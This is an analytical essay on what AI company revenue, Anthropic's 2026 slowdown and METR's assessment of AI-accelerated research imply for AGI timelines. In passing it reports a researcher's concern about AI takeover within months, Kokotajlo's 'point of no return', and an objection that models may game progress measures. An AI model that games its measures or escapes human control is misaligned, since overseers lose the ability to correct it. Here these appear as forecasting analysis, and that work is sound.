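Revenue of $1 trillion would be more informative. The world spends somewhat more than that on software each year, and the earlier estimate of what customers could spend on AI without reorganising was $300 billion to $660 billion. If revenue reached $1 trillion by spring 2028, someone with the normal-technology view would have to raise that estimate or accept that firms were reorganising quickly. Revenue would also exceed the top of Patel's December 2025 forecast for 2030. The idea that models lack some important ability would be easier to defend, because developers can keep selling one skill after another.

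If AI revenue reached $3 trillion, software budgets could not account for it, even if customers stopped buying all other software. Much of the money would have to come from wages, or from work that nobody pays for today. If this happened by early 2029, the normal-technology view would be very hard to defend. People who think AI is missing a key ability would have to concede that it could do a great deal of paid work without that ability. Someone who expects gradual automation could still keep that view, though Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation would start to look late.

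None of these positions could comfortably accommodate $10 trillion by the end of 2029. All of them could accommodate it in 2038.

These comparisons are loose. World output counts only the value each firm adds, whereas an AI company's revenue includes what it pays for chips and electricity. The comparison with wages also depends on how much developers charge. If they received only a tenth of the wages that AI replaced, $2 trillion in revenue would correspond to all remote work. Revenue could therefore fall well short of the last few rows even if AI were doing most office jobs.

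### Ten trillion dollars by 2029

The best version of the argument from scale came from a critic in the debate over Larsen's forecast, who could easily imagine AI companies earning $10 trillion a year without AGI. The critic reasoned that the world already spends roughly that much on engineering, medical advice, legal work and similar expertise, and that an AI slightly better than today's might take over much of this work after another decade of adoption, even if it stayed bad at comedy, physical labour and building better AI.

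A defender of Larsen had argued that a company could earn that much only if its AI was useful almost everywhere, since any major missing skill would shut it out of some industries. The critic's example persuaded the defender to narrow the claim. In the narrower version, AI not much better than today's might earn $10 trillion after spreading for a decade, but not by 2029, because nobody would have time to build all the products, transform the industries and outcompete the firms that failed to adapt. An AI that could immediately do the job of any human professional might earn that much by then.

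This argument is much better than the original because it relies on something many people with long timelines already believe. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations take decades to adapt to a new technology. If so, a technology that requires such adaptation can't earn $10 trillion within about three years, and AI that did earn it must have needed very little adaptation. They could reject that conclusion only by giving up their claim that new technologies spread slowly, which is the main reason for their view.

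Growth would have to be both fast and at a large scale to tell the views apart, because speed and size each have an ordinary explanation on their own. A start-up can multiply its revenue a hundredfold in a year by going from $1 million to $100 million, which may take only a few hundred customers. An industry can become enormous by growing moderately for long enough. The cautious forecaster's path reaches $10 trillion without any assumption about AGI.

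A very large increase in spending over a very short time is harder to explain. If the growth rate stays constant, revenue rises from $1.6 trillion in the second year to $6.4 trillion in the third. Customers would have to spend an extra $4.8 trillion, which is more than the world economy usually grows in a year. On the slowing path, they would have to spend about $0.5 trillion more.

Programming alone could not supply $10 trillion a year in revenue. If the world has 30 million professional programmers and AI companies collected $150,000 a year for each, far more than most of them earn, the total would be $4.5 trillion. Reaching $10 trillion would therefore require AI to be valuable in many occupations.

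Limited computing power makes the target even harder to reach. OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that this would be 2.5-fold growth a year if the 2027 figure is 12 gigawatts. At that pace, the two developers' computing power would grow about 21-fold by the end of 2029. For revenue to grow the required hundredfold, they would have to earn nearly five times as much from each unit of computing power as they do now.

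Erdil's 2025 essay on multi-decade timelines describes a precedent for rapid growth that stopped well short of this scale. By his figures, the revenue of internet companies worldwide doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth slowed by a factor of ten after the dotcom boom, and a quarter of a century later the total is still below $10 trillion.

The $10 trillion test would give its result very late. If AI could replace most professionals by the end of 2029, people would probably have noticed before anyone added up the revenue. For an earlier answer, the most useful period is roughly 2028, when the two paths already differ by a factor of two and AGI may still be in dispute.

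### The slowdown of late 2026

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* that some investors left a private meeting with the company expecting that it would have to restrain its valuation target. But OpenAI's growth sped up in the same quarter, to nearly 50%, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The table gives each quarter's growth over the previous one, with the equivalent annual multiple in brackets.

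| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second | 144% (35-fold) | 18% (1.9-fold) | 76% (9.6-fold) |
| Third | 47% (4.6-fold) | 49% (5.0-fold) | 48% (4.7-fold) |

The combined pace halved, but it still matched the 4.7-fold growth of 2025, which astonished people at the time. A quarterly rate of 47% is much lower than 144%, but it would still raise revenue from $17 billion a quarter to $79 billion within a year.

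The slowdown may have gone further than these figures suggest. Quarterly revenue is a total over three months, so the 47% mostly reflects growth between the middle of May and the middle of August. Anthropic's run rate, a more recent measure, was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July. Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion at the end of September, and it reached $81 billion a month later. It therefore grew 9% in two months and then 14% in one, for a total of 25% over the three months, or 2.4-fold a year. The July figure comes from the press and could be off by several billion dollars, but Anthropic was clearly growing much more slowly than in the spring.

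A shortage of computing power is one plausible cause. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that demand for computing hardware exceeded the company's expectations. Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would have ordered most of its computers for summer 2026 by summer 2025, when its run rate was below $9 billion. Computing power that grows 2.5- to 3-fold a year grows by only 26% to 32% a quarter. Even 47% revenue growth therefore required Anthropic to earn more from each unit of computing power or use a larger share of its computers to serve customers.

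If the shortage was the main cause, the slowdown is weak evidence about what the models can do, and growth should recover when new capacity arrives. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts fit badly with this explanation, because a company that can't meet demand has little reason to lower its prices. These reductions cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but Nolan notes that some of them came with new model versions, which may be cheaper to run.

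Another possibility is that most programmers who want a coding agent now have one. This would favour long timelines more than the other explanations do, because the spring's growth would have come from a single market, with the next one yet to open. OpenAI's results count against this explanation. 杨 reports that, according to Friar, the company's enterprise business doubled from one quarter to the next, helped by coding and cybersecurity products, while consumer sales grew by 20%. Each now brings in half of OpenAI's revenue, or $5 billion. These figures imply second-quarter revenue of $2.5 billion from enterprise and $4.2 billion from consumers, which matches the $6.7 billion total that OpenAI reported.

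If we treat all of Anthropic's revenue as business revenue, the two companies' sales to businesses rose by 56% in three months, from $14.1 billion to $22.0 billion, which is too fast for a saturated market. Anthropic's growth probably slowed partly because OpenAI won customers who would otherwise have bought more Claude. OpenAI's split between business and consumer sales may not be reliable, though. In August, according to The Next Web, Friar told investors that business customers already brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. That doesn't match $2.5 billion out of $6.7 billion, unless she was using a different definition or a later month.

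Anthropic's own price cuts explain only about 5 of the 97 percentage points by which its growth fell. That figure doesn't include the effect of some customers leaving for cheaper suppliers. Corporate customers had been moving tasks to cheaper Chinese models, which led OpenAI to cut prices on two of its newest models. This kind of competition can hold revenue down while AI keeps improving, so slower growth caused by it would be a poor reason to lengthen timelines.

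The last explanation is that the spring's growth came from a one-time jump in demand for coding agents, a possibility that You and Bye raised before the third-quarter figures existed. A burst followed by slower growth fits Anthropic's quarterly results well. A return to the company's earlier trend doesn't quite fit, because it had been growing 7- to 10-fold a year before the jump and grew at only a 4.6-fold annual pace after it.

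The most likely explanation seems to be the end of the jump and the shortage of computing power, with competition from OpenAI contributing. Growth in 2027 should help to tell these causes apart. If Anthropic's sales grow faster as its new data centres open, the shortage was holding it back. If it has spare computers and has to cut prices to fill them, weak demand was the problem.

Growth in a single quarter can be a poor guide to the longer trend. Early in 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's revenue had been growing 7-fold a year since the previous July, down from 10-fold before that. The company then tripled its run rate in three months. In April, Semafor reported that OpenAI's growth had slowed sharply, but the slowdown ended in July.

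### A slowdown has to count too

If faster growth would make someone more confident in short timelines, slower growth must make them less confident. This follows from the rules of probability. Before the figures come out, a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 has to equal the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(AGI) = P(fast) × P(AGI given fast) + P(slow) × P(AGI given slow)

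If one of the two later probabilities is above the starting point, the other has to be below it.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, and thinks fast growth next year is 60% likely if AGI is that near and 40% likely if it isn't. The overall chance of fast growth is then 46%. Fast growth would raise the forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 to 39%, and slow growth would lower it to 22%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chances of fast and slow growth, is still 30%.

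The two changes needn't be the same size. If the forecaster had been almost sure of fast growth, with chances of 90% and 80%, then fast growth would raise the 30% only to 33%, while slow growth would cut it to 18%. Continued growth would therefore add little support to the case of people who say the trend is certain to continue, while a slowdown would weaken it a lot.

For a slowdown to help tell the views apart, growth also has to be slower than people expected, not just slower than in the previous quarter. For Anthropic, we can use sixfold growth, the middle of the AI Futures Project's August estimate, as the short-timelines forecast, and 2.5- to 3.5-fold growth, the range that seemed reasonable in January, as the long-timelines forecast. If quarterly surprises are independent, a σ of 0.25 for a single quarter matches the annual value of 0.5.

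On these assumptions, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue has a likelihood ratio between 1.0 and 1.2, because 4.6-fold growth is proportionally at least as close to sixfold as to 3.5-fold. The quarter that worried investors was therefore not evidence against short timelines. But the run rate grew 25% between the end of July and the end of October, which has a ratio of about 0.7 and would lower a 30% probability of short timelines to 23%. The two periods overlap, so multiplying the ratios would double-count some of the evidence. Quarterly figures are also noisy enough that the true ratio is probably closer to 1.

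Forecasters with short timelines have applied the symmetry rule unevenly. You and Bye wrote that each further quarter of extremely fast growth is important evidence about AI's trajectory, which commits them to counting a slow quarter as evidence too. They looked for a slowdown, but they put the signs of slowing within 2026 in a note, while in their main text they call the year's acceleration astonishing.

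The AI Futures Project cited Anthropic's sales when it shortened its timelines in the spring. By November sales growth had slowed, and the project shortened its timelines again without using revenue in any of its five simple models. It had a good reason for this, although it looks like counting revenue only when it supports shorter timelines. METR's study had given the project direct evidence of faster technical progress, and the project had already lowered its growth estimate in August. Still, the slower revenue growth should have made the November change slightly smaller than it would otherwise have been.

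The same rule applies to people who expect slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor can't cite autumn revenue as support without a forecast that spring revenue could contradict, and they don't appear to have cited it.

One sceptic in the debate over Schubert's essay offered bets, which commit both sides before the result is known. The sceptic bet that Anthropic's run rate would not reach $125 billion by the end of 2026, and looks likely to win, since reaching it would take 54% growth in the last two months of the year. The sceptic had also cited a leaked company projection of $150 billion in revenue for 2029, and Anthropic's run rate is already more than half of that. If the run rate passes $150 billion in 2027, that should count against the sceptic's expectations as much as missing $125 billion in 2026 would count in their favour. The sceptic also bet that the run rate would be below $200 billion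 on June 1, 2027. If Anthropic keeps growing at its third-quarter pace, its run rate will be about $198 billion on that date.

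## Could AGI be near even if revenue were modest?

Slower AI revenue growth than expected, such as a stall in 2027, should make anyone less confident in short timelines. How much less depends on whether AGI could arrive without very large sales beforehand. It could if AI companies used their best models mainly to build better ones, because nobody pays them for that work.

### Patel's argument from missing revenue

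In December 2025 Patel argued that AI companies' low revenue showed their models lacked something human workers have. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Firms would willingly spend trillions a year on an AI that could do everything such a worker does, but AI companies were earning far less than that.

He disputed the explanation that adoption is slow with an example from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who pointed out that skilled immigrants go straight to work in economies that have not prepared for them.

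Patel illustrated the missing ability with a dinner conversation. A biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thought people are worth paying because nobody has to train them separately for each small task and each laboratory's way of preparing slides.

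He estimated that revenue was 10,000-fold too low, which overstated the gap. The combined run rate was about $30 billion and the world pays roughly $20 trillion a year for remote work, so the gap was closer to 700-fold. By November 2026 it had shrunk to about 150-fold. If low revenue is a sign that models lack ability, then this change is a sign that they have gained some of it.

Modest revenue is good evidence that today's models can't replace most office workers, because if they could, AI companies would soon be earning much more. But it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. If a company finishes training AGI in March 2028, its revenue through February will include nothing from AGI. Low revenue implies long timelines only if AI improves slowly enough for sales to build up before AGI arrives.

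The Substack writer daveshap replied that the gap between test scores and productivity reflected an early stage in the technology's cycle, and that industry wasn't waiting for an AI that could drop into a human job. This argument is close to the normal-technology view and describes the AI tools of 2025 well, but it doesn't really answer Patel's question of what firms would do if offered a drop-in worker.

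Revenue could be modest even if AGI were near, because revenue depends on price. Todd (2026) notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that competition from open-source models probably keeps prices below what AI is worth to customers. AI could therefore do trillions of dollars' worth of work while AI companies earn much less.

### Why Patel changed his mind

In 2025 Patel had already rejected the idea that AI would reach AGI by automating AI research. He found it "super implausible" that automated researchers could work out how to learn as people do while lacking a child's basic learning abilities. He also doubted that AI companies would bother to teach their models a consultant's PowerPoint skills if they expected to automate research soon.

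Patel dropped this objection in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

Progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. These models still couldn't learn a job the way a new employee does, but they had solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. That counts against the claim that an AI must learn like a child before it can make major discoveries.

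Patel thinks AI research suits such models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so a proof that brings no new concepts may disappoint them. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, which it can measure. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Researchers had important parts of it before it was introduced in 2017, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier. A model that tirelessly combined known ideas might find the next such design.

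He also cites AI companies' own use of AI. Over the summer of 2026, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

None of these reasons concerns sales, and Patel still thinks that current models lack something. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He has changed his view of how AI might acquire the missing abilities. He expects better learning algorithms to help with everything, as the transformer did when it spread from translation to images. Automated researchers could then make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

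Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, partly agrees. He thinks models will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, which will make experiments far easier, but he doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature. Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work of building AGI is defining measures of progress that a model can't game. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. If he is wrong, automated researchers might make rapid progress towards the wrong targets.

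### The economy as a late indicator

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the economic effects of advanced AI might appear too late to be a useful warning. He thought the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could easily come years before world economic growth sped up.

Kokotajlo argued that faster growth would be a result of more capable AI, so using growth to predict AI is like extrapolating global temperatures to predict fossil fuel use. The abilities that speed up the economy may also differ from those that bring about a point of no return, and each takes its own time to have an effect. He didn't rule out that faster growth would come before the point of no return, but he thought anyone who expected them to arrive together had to explain why.

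Several of his scenarios apply to revenue as well:

- The first human-level AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, so hardly any employer would use it in place of a person.
- Rival superpowers keep their best AI to themselves instead of selling it.
- Research tools improve so quickly that developers have built several better generations by the time the first one has changed the economy. Kokotajlo called this a "sonic boom".

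Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed. He told Kokotajlo that AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products had, so companies could deploy them widely in the months or years before much better versions existed.

Sales in 2026 support Christiano on this point. Coding agents earned tens of billions of dollars within about a year of becoming good enough for many customers to buy. AI revenue also responds to AI much sooner than world output does, because AI revenue is still a small part of world output. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore weaker against revenue than against GDP. In one of his own scenarios, weaker AI systems make enormous profits before the point of no return.

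Christiano has since become much more worried about the near future. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano sees a risk of AI taking over within six to twelve months. If that happened, world economic growth would have very little time to speed up first.

### How progress can bypass sales

An AI company could use its own models to speed up its research a great deal without its revenue changing noticeably. When Anthropic's researchers use Claude, no customer pays for it. Even very heavy internal use is small compared with sales. If 200 researchers each used $7,000 of AI a day for 250 working days, that would come to $350 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's run rate.

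A company can also keep its best model for itself. It may want to test the model's safety, prevent rivals from copying it or avoid the expense of running it for millions of people. The company can then use the model for research for months before it brings in any revenue.

Some achievements have little commercial value. OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium Prize problem in autumn 2026, and the company's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November. At that rate, OpenAI takes in the equivalent of the $1 million prize roughly every ten minutes.

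The largest effect could come from computing power. If a company triples its compute in a year while cutting the share that serves customers from 60% to 20%, the amount serving customers stays the same. Its revenue also stays the same if it earns as much per unit of that compute. Investors would then see no revenue growth, even though the company's research compute had risen sixfold, from 40% of the original total to 240%.

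This would be very expensive, though. Had the company kept serving customers with 60% of its compute, its revenue would have tripled. At Anthropic's October run rate, it would be giving up about $160 billion a year. A company would need patient investors or great confidence in its research, and its rivals would take the customers. Anthropic's spring results suggest that it did the opposite, by shifting compute to customers or leaving less of it idle. AGI could be near while revenue is modest, but that isn't what happened in 2026.

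### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence about research automation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

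METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The pace of Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, and that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

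METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, though it is very unsure of this figure. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, and researchers described only "signs of life".

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The published evidence is also less clear-cut than the headline. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests. Models also increasingly score too close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks for the tests to separate them well. Lorica (2026)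 points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to complex real-world work.

Even so, the finding surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

A doubled pace also implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026) works out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is a METR employee but took no part in the assessment.

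1. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must grow by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times.
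3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models, which supports Cotra's estimate only weakly, since self-reports of this kind have varied widely. If Cotra is even roughly right, Anthropic's AI was doing an enormous amount of valuable work for which the company booked no revenue.

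### What METR saw and revenue didn't show

Anthropic's revenue was also growing very quickly at the time, so an outsider might have guessed that something had changed, but could not have told from sales that the change was in research. The sales growth had several other possible causes, including more compute and the spread of coding agents among existing customers. The timing also differed, with Claude's share of research leadership rising from under 1% to over 26% between February and August while Anthropic's sales growth slowed sharply over the summer.

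METR's assessment doesn't settle whether models are getting more useful at messy work. Revenue is better evidence on that question because customers don't pay for a higher index score. Revenue figures also come out every quarter, whereas METR needed Anthropic's permission and eleven weeks for its assessment. If the index keeps rising twice as fast but sales to customers outside software barely grow, that would support Lambert's view that faster research isn't leading to general ability.

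Low revenue is weaker evidence for long timelines because AGI could come from research automated inside a company. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030. If AGI does arrive by then, they think there is a 60% chance that it comes through models that get steadily more useful to everyone, and a 40% chance that it comes through automated research inside a company. They put the chance of disappointing revenue in 2027 and 2028 at 10% in the first case, 50% in the second, and 60% if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030.

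The probability of disappointing revenue if AGI is near is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26. Dividing by 0.60 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.43, so the forecaster should lower their probability that AGI is near from 30% to 16%. If they considered only the public route, the ratio would be 0.17 and the probability would fall to 7%. Low revenue is still evidence against short timelines in this example, but it lowers the probability by 14 percentage points instead of 23. The forecaster should also think that AGI, if it is near, is 77% likely to come by the internal route, up from 40%.

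### Revenue as a cause of progress

Revenue has so far been a sign of what AI can do, but it also helps pay for better AI, through the loop that You and Bye described and Todd calls a flywheel. The amounts are large enough to matter well beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the two companies account for about a third of the compute coming online in a year.

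A revenue shortfall could delay AGI even if the models were improving on schedule. Anthropic has to pay $451.6 billion for purchases and leases by the end of 2030. If its revenue stayed at the October run rate of $81 billion until then, it would take in about $340 billion. Investors would have to cover the remaining $110 billion or so, plus salaries and all other expenses, even though the company had stopped growing.

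How long the delay would be depends on how well AI labour can make up for missing compute. A model by Thomas Kwa, published as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, treats research output as

research output = labour^α × compute^ζ

Labour here includes the help researchers get from AI. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is roughly 0.21 and ζ is roughly 0.69, so compute matters much more than labour. The model assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029.

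If tight budgets cut compute growth to 1.5-fold a year for two years, compute would reach only a third of its expected level. Research output would be 0.33^0.69, or a little under half, of its expected level. Making up the loss would take about 36 times as much labour, or three times as much on Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Both calculations leave out the compute needed to train the final model, which clever researchers can only partly replace. Kwa lists slower growth in compute and staff around 2030 among the ways progress could stall, but Kwa's model doesn't link revenue to compute, so it can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

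Anthropic normally books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so weak sales in 2027 would mostly affect the compute available in 2028 and 2029. Weak sales would therefore come too late to delay AGI that arrives in early 2028, but they could easily push AGI from 2030 to 2032. They would hardly change a forecast of AGI in 2050.

### When the sign and the cause disagree

The same change in revenue can mean different things for today's models and tomorrow's, depending on why it happened.

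| What happens to revenue | What it suggests about today's models | Its effect on later models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It falls short because models disappoint customers | They are less useful than expected | Slower progress |
| It falls short because close rivals cut prices | Very little | Slower progress |
| It falls short because a company moves compute to research | Very little, or that its research is going well | Faster progress, while funding lasts |
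| It rises because more cloud providers sell the same models | Very little | Faster progress |

Suppose the price war was equally likely whether or not AGI is near, so that it is no evidence about today's models. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance might still think that a fifth of that chance depends on compute the companies can no longer afford, and so lower the estimate to 24%. Most of the lost six points should go to the early 2030s, because a shortage of money would delay the work without making it harder.

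If sales fell short because the models disappointed customers, the forecaster would have a second reason to lower the estimate. With a likelihood ratio of 0.7 for that evidence about the models, the estimate would fall from 30% to 23%, and the loss of compute would then reduce it to about 18%.

This two-step calculation works only if the ratio of 0.7 leaves out the effect on compute. If a forecaster instead estimates how often revenue falls short in cases where AGI arrives by 2030, the estimate already includes that effect, because a lack of money would make that combination rarer. Subtracting the fifth as well would count the effect twice.
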